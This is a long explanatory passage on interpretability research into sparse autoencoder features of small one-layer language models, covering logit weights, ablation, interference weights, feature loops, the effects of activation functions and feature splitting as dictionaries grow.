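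Most of the feature's logit weights are near zero. A much smaller group of weights is far higher and appears to belong to Arabic characters and tokens that help encode them. These tokens include the bytes D8 and D9 (in hexadecimal), which begin the encoding of many Arabic letters. This fits the feature's activations, because once one letter is complete, the first byte of another is likely to follow.

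The team considered three ways in which logit weights could exaggerate the feature's importance. The activations might be too weak for the weights to matter, other parts of the model might already have made the Arabic tokens extremely unlikely, or the fixed matrix L might be a poor substitute for the real layer norm. Ablation, which means removing the feature and running the rest of the model as usual, addresses all three. At every token in a text, the team replaced the MLP activations with

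x′ = x − fᵢ dᵢ

and recorded how the probability of the actual next token changed. The calculation starts from the true activations rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's errors on the rest of x don't affect the comparison. In a one-layer model, attention comes before the MLP, so removing the feature at one position can change only the prediction made at that position. In one short Arabic passage, ablation made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting a full stop. Across the examples shown, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Its effects were larger where it was more active.

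The researchers also sampled text from the model with A/1/3450 fixed at its highest observed activation. The prompt was the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which has an obvious continuation even for a very weak model. The output was consistent with interpreting the feature as one for Arabic script. This test adds less evidence than ablation does, because a feature with large logit weights on Arabic tokens is almost bound to produce them at maximum strength. Ablation tests the feature at the strengths that occur in ordinary text, where other parts of the model also affect the output.

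The team checked that the SAE had not simply found a neuron that already represented Arabic. Among the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron, they found only one Arabic text across all neurons. The neuron it activated had 18 English texts and one Cyrillic text as its other examples. The neuron whose activity most closely follows the feature's responds to a mixture of languages. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian and Korean, and its weights on Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on average, with some negative. Different languages are good candidates for sharing neurons because they rarely occur together.

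### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken and colleagues repeated these tests on three more features and found correlations between activation and score ranging from 0.38 to 0.8. The lower correlations are mostly because a good automatic score is hard to write.

The DNA feature responds to long strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and promotes tokens such as AGT and GCC. For this feature, the score models DNA as a random string of the four letters and requires at least two tokens, because a token like CAT also occurs outside DNA. The feature's activity has a correlation of 0.8 with the sign of the score, which is positive if a string is more probable as random DNA than under the token frequencies of the training data. Where the two disagree, the feature is usually right. For example, the score fails on "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature is also active on the punctuation between "5" and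 "TCT" in "5'-TCT", which conventionally marks one end of a DNA strand. Ablating the feature there makes the model worse at predicting the sequence that follows.

The correlation for the base64 feature is only 0.38, which Bricken and colleagues attribute mainly to a score that is too broad. The score treats base64 as a random mixture of letters, digits and two symbols. Hexadecimal strings fit this description much better than ordinary text does, so they also score highly, but a separate feature responds to them. Other base64 features also respond to some of the tokens on which this one is inactive.

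The Hebrew feature has a correlation of 0.55. Some of its strong activations fall on spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text, which the score counts as non-Hebrew. It also doesn't respond to some tokens that activate a companion feature instead. The companion feature responds to the first byte of a split Hebrew letter and raises the probability of the bytes that can complete it. None of the neurons has Hebrew script among its top examples. The neuron most correlated with the feature is the same mixed-language neuron as for Arabic, with a correlation of just 0.1.

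All four features have close counterparts in model B. The team chose them because their contexts are easy to define. A comparable score for text about fantasy games, for example, would be hard to write. To look beyond such cases, the researchers gave the language model Claude a short explanation of a feature and asked which tokens the feature was likely to promote. Half the candidates were tokens with high logit weights and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons. The link between activation and effect therefore extends beyond the four selected features, but it is far from perfect.

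### Interference weights

Few of the logit weights in the large group around zero are exactly zero. The Arabic feature slightly raises or lowers the scores of thousands of tokens that have nothing to do with Arabic. Bricken and colleagues called these small effects interference weights, and suspected that the model would do better without most of them but can't avoid them.

This happens because every feature in model A acts on the vocabulary through a residual stream of 128 dimensions, too few to set its effects on all the tokens independently. In the invented model above, suppose that a fourth token, "jam", has the unembedding vector (1, 0) so that another feature can promote it. The original feature writes (2, 1), so it adds 2 to the logit of "jam", or 1 after the same shift as before, even if "jam" never follows the text that activates the feature. Moving the vector for "jam" would remove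 this effect but change how every other feature acts on the token.

Comparing the two host models supports this account. Matching features in models A and B tend to have large logit weights on the same tokens, while their small weights look like unrelated noise. One would expect this if each model learned the same useful effects but represented them differently in its residual stream.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the pattern in a network where the useful weights are known. The network receives 100 variables, each active 2% of the time, compresses them into 20 numbers and must then output the original 100:

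h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Ideally, each input would affect only its own output. But the effective weights between inputs and outputs are the entries of WᵀW, and a matrix that passes through 20 dimensions can't link 100 inputs to 100 outputs without cross-connections. The researchers distinguished useful weights from interference by removing each effective weight in turn and measuring the change in the loss. The histogram of weights resembled the one for the Hebrew feature, with many interference weights near zero and a separate group of useful ones. When they trained a second network from another random seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights were independent.

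In this simple network, one could remove the interference by ignoring all small weights. That would not work for the base64 feature, because its useful and accidental logit weights overlap in size. For instance, the token "fr" can occur in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French, so even a useful increase in its score may be small. Olah and colleagues produced a similar overlap by giving the simple network a more complicated task, with 128 variables in 16 dimensions. They searched for settings that would make the network resemble the language model, and the match was best when they stopped training early. The resemblance therefore shows that superposition can produce such weights, but not that it produced those in model A. Olah and colleagues express low confidence in all the note's claims.

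More direct evidence comes from a trained language model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, used a one-layer transformer without layer norm, so that the products of its matrices give exact effects on the logits. It has a residual stream of 256 numbers, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The researchers obtained features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the MLP's input and predicts its output. They judged each weight by its helpfulness, the average increase in loss when they removed it, and by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities. For a weight w from a feature with activation f to a token with probability p,

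effectiveness = ½ w² · average of f² p(1 − p)

A large weight can thus have almost no effect if the token is improbable. When w and f both equal 1, effectiveness is 0.105 for a token with a probability of 30%, but 0.00005 for one with a probability of 0.01%.

In the clearest example, the token "IN" affects the logits directly through the residual stream, and its largest weight promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. The SAE or transcoder can't have caused this, because the weight connects two tokens and involves no learned features.

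A Chinese-text feature had its largest logit weights on the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful and easy to understand. But a feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these were ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but harmful weights remained among the helpful ones. A list of top logit weights can therefore mislead readers about what a feature does, and ablation on real text is more reliable.

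Interference on this scale might be less common in model A. Turner and colleagues trained their transformer on about 98 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the number used for model A, and its loss was still falling when they stopped. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights in their expanded description of the model, including those between tokens and features, increased the loss on held-out text by only about 0.01, from 3.38.

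### Features as actions

In a one-layer transformer, no attention or MLP block comes after the only MLP, so its features affect the model's prediction only by changing the logits directly. One can therefore describe each feature either by the text that activates it or by the tokens it promotes. For example, the base64 feature activates on base64 text and makes more base64 likely.

Describing a feature by its effect on the prediction sometimes makes better sense of its activations. One feature in the smallest dictionary for model A is most active on "the" in mathematical prose, but it also responds to words such as "special" and "this", which a detector of "the" should not do. Its logit weights favor words such as "denominator" and "latter", which can all continue a noun phrase in a mathematical text. The same kinds of words follow "special" and "this", so a feature whose role is to promote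 them should be active there too. Bricken and colleagues also found a feature that promotes the "19" in "COVID-19", which is easier to describe by its effect than by its input.

In a one-layer model, a feature's logit weights (its direct product with the unembedding) cover every route from the feature to the output. In a deeper model, later features can pass on, change or cancel the feature's effect, and the logit weights miss these routes. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behavior.

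### Loops through generated text

When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so a feature can promote a token that activates another feature one step later. Bricken and colleagues compared the resulting patterns to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules.

In the simplest case, a feature promotes tokens that keep it active at the next step. The base64 feature, for example, promotes plausible pieces of base64 such as "Qg" and "zA". Names in all-caps snake case, such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, involve two features. One is active on the capitalized words and promotes an underscore, and the other is active on the underscore and promotes another capitalized word.

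The tokenizer creates similar pairs for some writing systems. It usually splits a Tamil character into two tokens, one that roughly identifies the script and one that specifies the character, so two features alternate. Chinese is less regular because common characters have their own tokens and others are split. One feature covers complete characters and the second parts of split ones, because either can be followed by a complete character or the first part of a split one. Another feature covers first parts and promotes the tokens that can complete them.

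A system of four features produces simple HTML, such as a `<div>` tag, a line break with two tabs, and then a `<span>` tag. This description omits what happens after a token such as "href", which begins a link address inside a tag. These examples all come from the dictionary with 512 features, where the patterns are simple enough to draw. In larger dictionaries, a chain of features reproduces part of a standard phrase from software licenses, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The phrase probably occurred many times in the training data, and the chain seems to be a form of memorization.

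The features in these systems are connected only through the token that the model adds to the text and then takes as input at the next step. All the features belong to the same layer, so none can feed into another while the model computes a single prediction, and the systems are therefore not circuits inside the network. If a person typed the underscore instead of the model, the underscore feature would respond in the same way.

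The loop arises because capitalized words and underscores alternate in real code, not because the features were trained to work together. During training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and its predictions don't affect what comes next in that text. Training shapes each feature to improve its own predictions. Bricken and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could be different because the model trains on text it has generated itself. Features that interact through that text could adapt to each other.

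## How the layer's width and activation function shape the features

An SAE on an MLP layer involves two activation functions. The host model's function produces the neuron values x, which the SAE has to reproduce. The SAE's own function turns the sums in its encoder into feature activations. In model A, both are ReLUs. GELU-1L uses GELU, so x contains negative numbers, but its SAE still uses a ReLU, so the feature activations are never negative.

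Bricken and colleagues deliberately kept the SAE simple. They had tried several classic dictionary-learning methods, which search for a good combination of directions separately for each input, but worried that these methods might be strong enough to recover features from x that the host itself can't access. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, and a neural network certainly doesn't do it. An SAE computes its features with one matrix and one ReLU, much as an MLP layer computes its neurons, so it should be about as good at picking out features as the host's own layers.

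This is a reason to use a simple encoder, but not to copy the host's activation function. Copying does help when a substitute has to reproduce the whole MLP. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, trained sparse substitutes for the MLPs of four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Substitutes whose hidden units used GELU or a gated function were much more accurate than those with a ReLU. These substitutes start from the MLP's input, so they must reproduce the effect of the activation function. An SAE on the activations starts after that function has been applied, so copying it is less likely to help.

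### Directions that never reach the output

Model A and GELU-1L both have four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so the down-projection discards at least three quarters of the dimensions of x. These dimensions are combinations of neurons whose effects cancel, so all the neurons can still affect the output.

Suppose that four neurons write to a residual stream of only one number, with output weights of 1, 2, −1 and 1. Two different sets of activations then give the same output:

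(2, 1, 1, 0): 2 · 1 + 1 · 2 + 1 · (−1) + 0 · 1 = 3

(0, 1, 0, 1): 0 · 1 + 1 · 2 + 0 · (−1) + 1 · 1 = 3

Changing any one neuron alone would change the output, but both activation vectors give an MLP output of 3, so nothing after the MLP can distinguish them. The vectors differ by (2, 0, 1, −1). If an SAE on the activations reconstructed the first vector as the second, its squared error would be 6, although the model's prediction would stay the same. An SAE on the MLP output would receive the same input in both cases.

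Nanda measured how much of each learned direction in GELU-1L lies in the dimensions that the down-projection discards. For random directions, the share would average 75%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The shares for the SAE's directions varied much more, so those directions are not random relative to the down-projection. Even so, a significant fraction of each one lies in the discarded dimensions and can't affect the prediction.

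He concluded that it is probably better to train on the MLP output. The SAE would need a quarter of the parameters and compute, and it would use none of its capacity on dimensions that the down-projection discards. The compute saving matters less for small SAEs, because running the host takes most of the compute. He guessed that the down-projection doesn't change the features much. He thought of this only after training his SAEs, so he had no comparison on GELU-1L. When he later trained on the MLP output of a two-layer GELU model, he got some truly dead features and rather few ultralow-density ones, unlike on GELU-1L. He had changed both the host's depth and where the SAE was attached, so either could be the cause.

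The argument for using the activations rather than the MLP output is that the activations have a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes determined by the architecture. These axes are the neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The MLP output has no such axes, since one could rotate its coordinates and adjust the matrices before and after to match without changing the model's predictions.

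*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* indicates how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, a far deeper model. The researchers gave the model openings such as "The parents", which it should continue with "are" rather than "is". For each type of unit, such as neurons or MLP output coordinates, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two logits, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed the rest at their average values. Preserving the difference took about 100 times fewer neurons than MLP output coordinates. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect result, and the neurons did about as well as features from SAEs on the MLP output.

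These results are evidence against interpreting the output's coordinates individually, but researchers can still train an SAE on the output, because an SAE learns its own directions and doesn't need meaningful axes. If they train on the output instead of the neurons, though, they can no longer see which neurons make up a feature or check whether the SAE has merely rediscovered a single neuron.

### Width relative to the task

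A layer needs superposition only if it has more true features to represent than neurons, so a narrow layer can be wide enough for a task that needs few features. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) tested this on one-layer transformers that forecast time series such as electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates. Depending on the dataset, the residual stream has 16 to 128 dimensions, and the MLP has twice as many GELU neurons. The models forecast about as well as a published three-layer version on most of the benchmarks used for both.

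Yıldırım trained SAEs on the MLP activations with 0.5, 1, and 4 times as many features as neurons, then replaced the real activations with the reconstructions. On average, the effect on forecasting error differed by only 0.214% between the smallest and largest dictionaries. Multiplying the ten most active features by five also changed the forecasts very little. He found no sign of strong superposition and suggested that these benchmarks don't require the rich representations that language does.

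In language model A, by contrast, going from 4,096 to 131,072 features raised the loss recovered from 79% to 94.5%, although its dictionaries were much larger than the forecasting ones. But the evidence from forecasting is indirect. The largest dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately than the smallest, yet the forecasts did not improve. The down-projection may partly explain this. It discards at least half the dimensions in these hosts, and a larger dictionary could reconstruct the discarded part better without affecting the output. Dead features were common in the large dictionaries only on the traffic data, where they made up more than half the features at three of the four forecast lengths. On the other seven datasets, no more than 7% were dead.

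### ReLU and GELU neurons

A ReLU neuron with a negative input outputs exactly zero. GELU is a smoother function that lets small negative values through:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Here Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1.

| Input z | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 |

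The lowest possible output is about −0.17, at an input near −0.75. These formulas have three implications for an SAE, which are inferences rather than measured results.

A neuron that is off always outputs zero in a ReLU model, but its output still varies from token to token in a GELU model. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,048 neurons in GELU-1L are off, and that their values vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.05. The SAE's constant offset can account for the averages, but the remaining variation has a squared length of about 1,800 · 0.05² = 4.5, the same as a single neuron with a value of 2.1. The SAE has to leave this variation as error or use features to describe it.

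The variation may also carry information. Inputs of −0.2 and −0.6 both become zero in a ReLU neuron, but a GELU neuron outputs −0.08 and −0.16. A true feature that only makes some neurons' negative inputs more negative changes those neurons' outputs in a GELU transformer but not in a ReLU one, so its direction could involve more neurons with GELU.

Negative weights in a feature's direction also work differently in ReLU and GELU hosts. The activations of a ReLU host are never negative, so in an accurate reconstruction, a feature can only subtract from a neuron what the offset or other features have added to it. The three largest weights of the Arabic-script feature in model A are negative, so the feature must be reducing other contributions in this way. In a GELU host, a feature can also represent a slightly negative activation directly.

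The published SAEs aren't enough to test these inferences. GELU-1L differs from model A in its activation function, but it is also four times as wide and was trained differently on different data, and Nanda used a different method to restart dead features. Any of these differences could change the features an SAE finds. No published study seems to vary only the activation function of a one-layer language model and compare the features of SAEs trained on each version.

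### How many neurons a feature uses

Nanda wanted to know how many neurons make up a feature because this affects whether anyone can explain how the MLP computes it. A single GELU neuron is fairly easy to reason about because it adds up evidence for something and becomes active once the total passes a threshold. A combination of up to about ten neurons might still make sense in these terms, but he had no idea how to reason about a feature that involves hundreds.

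For each feature in his SAE on GELU-1L, leaving out the ultralow-density ones, he squared the direction's weights and calculated what share of the total came from the largest ones. He sorted the features into three groups:

- 92.1% were dense, with less than 35% of the total in their ten largest weights.
- 3.9% were close to a single neuron, which accounted for more than 35%, while the next nine added less than 10%.
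- 4.0% lay in between and involved roughly ten neurons.

These cutoffs are crude. A direction spread evenly over just 29 of the 2,048 neurons would count as dense, so the first group may contain very different kinds of features.

Features could be dense, meaning spread over many neurons, because the SAE's directions are random relative to the neurons. Nanda tested this with excess kurtosis, which measures how strongly a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. The weights of a random direction would follow a normal distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of zero, while a direction consisting of a single neuron would score about 2,040. Almost all the features scored clearly above zero, and the highest reached about 1,700. Most features are therefore spread over many neurons but still weight some of them far more heavily than chance would explain.

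Another reader of Nanda's report compared the directions with each other. For random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity of a pair averages zero, with a variance of 0.0005. Among the SAE's more frequent features, the variance was four times as high and the average was slightly positive. The effect remained after the reader excluded features made up of few neurons. This is surprising if one expects a model to keep its features as close to perpendicular as possible to reduce interference. Nanda shared that expectation but thought the numbers were probably too small to mean much.

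The SAE may add to the spread of features across neurons. Nanda couldn't rule out that its directions are very noisy and that the true features involve far fewer neurons. The discarded dimensions may also contribute, since any part of a direction that lies in them adds weights on neurons without changing the feature's effect on the output. One could separate these effects by removing the discarded part of each direction and counting the neurons again.

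Six of the first eight features that Nanda inspected outside the ultralow-density group seemed interpretable. In his experience, some quite dense features were interpretable too, but he did not systematically study how density relates to interpretability.

### SoLU, a function that favors single neurons

The best-controlled comparison of activation functions examined neurons rather than SAE features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build language models whose features line up with neurons from the start. GELU(z) is close to z · sigmoid(1.7z), where the sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1 that each neuron applies to its own input. The researchers replaced the sigmoid with the softmax, which makes the neurons compete:

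SoLU(z) = z · softmax(z)

Here z is the vector of inputs to all the neurons, and the multiplication is element by element. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). The function also penalizes spreading a feature over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (3.8, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(2, 2, 2, 2) = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

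The first keeps almost its full length, and the second shrinks to length 1. A feature therefore has a stronger effect if the model puts it on one neuron.

With this change alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer norm directly after the SoLU restored the lost performance, and the researchers used this version in most of their experiments. They trained pairs of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, identical except that one model in each pair was ordinary and the other used SoLU. They took 60 neurons from each model and showed evaluators about 20 texts that strongly activated each neuron, without revealing which model it came from. Evaluators had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the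 SoLU neurons. At 64 layers the difference was smaller, with rates of 33% and 42%.

SoLU accounts for only part of the improvement, since a 16-layer model with the extra layer norm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two. After publication, Elhage and colleagues also pointed out a weakness in the test, which covers only a neuron's strongest activations. Further experiments made them doubt that a neuron with one clear meaning at its strongest activations has one clear meaning in general, especially in a model designed to produce clear strong activations.

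In one-layer SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues had a second way to check a neuron, which was to multiply its output weights by the unembedding, as Bricken and colleagues later did with features. One neuron responds to base64 text, raises the logits of mixed-case fragments and lowers those of common English words. Others respond to text in capitals and to a number followed by a comma, as in "12,000". Elhage and colleagues also found a neuron for hexadecimal text in one of their smaller models. In model A, base64 and hexadecimal text each have their own SAE features, so some of what an SAE finds in a ReLU host may appear on single neurons in a SoLU host.

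Other features apparently became harder to see. The extra layer norm enlarges any vector that SoLU has shrunk, so if no single-neuron feature is active, a feature spread over many neurons can pass through SoLU at low strength and regain its full size. To look for this, one researcher took a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the extra layer norm. Unrelated text was much more common among the weaker activations after the layer norm than before it. The check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the difference was striking.

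The drop in performance and the recovery fit this account. SoLU alone penalized superposition, and the models got worse. The layer norm let them avoid this penalty, and they recovered. The team considered this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons.

The features an SAE learns from a SoLU model would probably depend on whether it is trained on activations from before or after the extra layer norm. The hidden features are small before the layer norm, so ignoring them adds little to the squared error, but the layer norm makes them large enough that ignoring them would raise the error noticeably. This is also an inference from the mechanism, since Elhage and colleagues studied only neurons.

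### One active neuron at a time

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron is active at a time. Even this full competition between neurons did not remove polysemantic neurons altogether. The earlier example of one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, shows why, and a general formula extends the explanation to contexts of any frequency.

Each context determines the next token, so without the neuron, the model's uncertainty about that token is ln 4, or about 1.39. A neuron that is active on a share q of the tokens can lower this by

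h(q) = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q)

A neuron that fires only for A is active a quarter of the time (q = ¼) and lowers the loss by 0.56, while one that fires for either A or B is active half the time (q = ½) and lowers it by 0.69. The function h is highest at q = ½, so the best neuron is active half the time, whether or not A and B have anything in common.

The incentive is stronger for rare contexts. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in model A's training data, and h(0.0013) is about 0.01, so an on-off neuron reserved for Arabic could lower the average loss by at most about 0.01. Real neurons take many values and work together, so this bound doesn't apply directly to model A, but it shows how little a model gains from reserving a neuron for a rare context.

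The same reasoning could apply to SAEs, which also must divide limited capacity among many contexts. Bricken and colleagues argue that it largely does not, because SAEs are trained on squared error rather than on predicting tokens. To illustrate the difference with the four contexts, we can represent each by a vector with a single 1, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for A, and use the neuron's state to select the best guess. With a neuron for A alone, the guess is perfect in A. In the other three contexts it is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), with a squared error of ⅔, so the average error is ¾ · ⅔ = ½. With a neuron for A and B, the guess is always split between two contexts, and the average error is also ½.

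Squared error is thus no lower for the polysemantic neuron. If A makes up 40% of the cases and the others 20% each, the error is lower for a neuron that covers A alone (0.40) than for one that covers A and B (0.47). The team took this as a reason to expect that the sparsity penalty can keep superposition out of the dictionary itself, so that researchers wouldn't have to decompose the SAE's features as well. But the example has only one neuron and contexts that never occur together, so it doesn't guarantee that every SAE feature will have a single meaning.

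### Bilinear layers and features from the weights

The SAE looks for features in activations, so what it finds depends on the text that researchers feed to the host. With a different kind of MLP, they can derive some directions from the weights alone. Many current language models use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the MLP's input r. Only one of the sums passes through an activation function σ:

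xₐ = (wₐ · r) · σ(vₐ · r)

A bilinear layer omits the activation function σ, so each neuron's output is the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. Expanding this product gives one term for every pair of inputs. A table with one coefficient per pair therefore describes exactly how the inputs combine, which no such table can do for a ReLU layer.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, used this to find out which inputs drive a chosen output, such as the logit of one token. They add up the neurons' tables, each weighted by the neuron's effect on that output, and get a single symmetric matrix Q. The MLP's contribution to the output is rᵀQr. Linear algebra can rewrite any such matrix in terms of perpendicular directions eᵢ, its eigenvectors, each with a number λᵢ, its eigenvalue:

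rᵀQr = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ · r)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately, and the size of its eigenvalue is a measure of its importance. Take an output that is simply the product of two inputs, r₁ · r₂. Its two eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of ½ and −½, so that

r₁ · r₂ = ¼ (r₁ + r₂)² − ¼ (r₁ − r₂)²

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, both terms are ¼ and cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Two eigenvectors together can therefore detect that two things are present at once.

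Pearce and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, with a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, 3,072 bilinear neurons and no layer norm. They could read some simple rules directly from the matrices. In one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights for predicting a quotation mark involved a verb such as "say" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon. To find rules that depend on broader context, they calculated the eigenvectors for the token "swim", after subtracting the average of other verbs such as "run" and "climb" to remove what verbs share. One eigenvector promotes "swim" when the story is about water animals, and another suppresses it when the water is rain, a puddle or a bath.

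The strongest eigenvector in favor of "swim" is somewhat polysemantic. It responds to "love to", which a verb can follow, and also to putting on clothes, where "swim" can begin "swimsuit". Pearce and colleagues had expected such cases. An eigenvector's activation is squared, so it responds equally to an input and its opposite, and one eigenvector can cover two patterns. The eigenvectors for one output are also perpendicular to each other, so they can't outnumber the dimensions, whereas the features in an SAE's dictionary can. The eigenvectors describe the layer's computation exactly, but they aren't necessarily the features a person would look for, and the researchers suggest combining the method with SAEs.

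In a deeper model the combination is necessary, because the unembedding no longer supplies meaningful outputs for the middle layers. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs in a six-layer TinyStories model. They describe a feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its matrix showed that it needs two input features at once, one for negation and another that promotes negative words. As in the example of r₁ · r₂, one positive and one negative eigenvalue stood out. Those two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers picked this case because it was clear, but in three models with 6, 12 and 16 layers, two eigenvectors were also enough for a correlation above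 0.75 on most features, counting only tokens on which the feature was active.

Using a bilinear layer raises the loss only slightly. In six-layer models that differed only in the type of gate, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337 on TinyStories, against 1.332 with a ReLU gate and 1.321 with the Swish gate common in current models. When the three were trained for the same time instead of on the same amount of data, their losses were nearly equal. A comparison like this is missing for ReLU and GELU hosts, but this one covers only the loss, not the features. The researchers also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually making its activation function linear during further training on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change.

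The weights of a bilinear model can also help judge an SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on one MLP of the 16-layer model, each for twice as long as the one before, and measured how well two eigenvectors predicted each feature's activations. The average correlation rose from 0.17 for the shortest run to 0.59 for the longest. The loss recovered rose only from 60% to 66%, so someone who judged the SAEs by that score might have stopped training much too early.

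## What happens as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues trained a series of SAEs on model A, labelled A/0 to A/5, with the same L1 coefficient and increasingly large dictionaries. A/0 has 512 features, one for each neuron, while A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384 and A/5 has 131,072. The loss recovered rises with dictionary size. Similar features form clusters, and these clusters gain members as the dictionary grows, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting.

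When researchers compare a smaller dictionary with a larger one, they find that several narrow features in the larger one respond to the text that activates one broad feature in the smaller one. The broad feature doesn't literally split, because each dictionary comes from its own training run.

### From one base64 feature to three

A/0 has a single base64 feature, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. A/1 has three, which together cover the same tokens, and A/2 has many more. Once the researchers worked out what each of the three features in A/1 responds to, having three for one context no longer looked like a fault in the method.

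One of the three base64 features fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. Both promote largely the same tokens, but the digit feature has much lower logit weights on digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins neighboring digits into one token. It splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", and never separates the 8 from the 9. After a single-digit token, the next token therefore can't be a digit, even if the string is random. Ten of the 64 base64 characters are digits, so ruling them out noticeably improves the prediction.

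The rule for the third feature was harder to find. The clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers decoded the texts that most strongly activate each of the three features, and only the third feature's texts contained stretches of readable ASCII (ordinary letters, digits and punctuation). Encoded ASCII is more regular than random base64, and a model can use this regularity to predict the next token. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, and ASCII uses only half of the 256 possible bytes, so the first character of each group of four must be a capital letter or one of a to f. The researchers decoded only the texts with the strongest activations, so the feature's weaker activations may follow a less tidy rule.

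### Why a small dictionary merges similar features

The three base64 features have similar directions, as is typical of features in a cluster. Bricken and colleagues plotted the directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2 on a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors close to each other. Features for base64 formed one tight group, and features for Arabic script formed another. The team concluded that their earlier picture, in which features push each other apart until they are roughly evenly spaced, was missing something important.

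Their preferred explanation is that features in a cluster have similar effects on the output. For example, features for full stops in different kinds of text should all promote a space followed by a capital letter. To do so, they need similar neuron activations, and therefore similar directions.

A short calculation shows why a small dictionary would merge such features. Suppose that two true features have directions of length one with a cosine similarity of c, that they are never active together, and that the dictionary has room for only one direction. If both are equally common, the best choice lies halfway between them. When either feature is active at strength 1, the squared error is

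(1 − c) / 2

The error is 0.05 when c = 0.9 and 0.5 when the directions are perpendicular, so merging two features from the same cluster produces a tenth as much error as merging two unrelated ones. A larger dictionary has room to separate the merged features.

### Mathematics and physics

A/0 has three features for technical writing. The researchers compared their activations with those of features in the larger dictionaries to see how they were related. For each pair of features, they took the tokens on which one was active and calculated the cosine similarity of the two features' activations on those tokens. They did the same with the other feature's tokens, kept the higher value, and linked the pair if it exceeded about 0.4.

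The larger dictionaries separate "the" from "a", which come before slightly different noun phrases, and distinguish between fields. The predictions become more specific too:

| Dictionary | Text in which the feature responds to "the" | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A/0 | mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2 | machine learning | dataset, classifier |

Two other features in A/2 show the same specialization. One for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

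Some features in the larger dictionaries have links to several features in a smaller one, so features merge as well as split. A feature for "the" in physics, for instance, could overlap with both a general feature for "the" and one for physics. If features only split, the links would form a tree, with each narrow feature descending from one broad feature. The merging suggests that some new features are combinations of old ones rather than parts of them. The exact number of mergers means little, because the researchers chose the cutoff of 0.4 partly to keep the diagram readable.

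### Features for a single token

Small dictionaries contain many features that activate strongly on a single token, apparently every time it occurs. One responds to " P", the start of words such as " Pattern" when the tokenizer splits them. Such a feature seems pointless, because the model could learn which tokens usually follow " P" through the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, without using the MLP.

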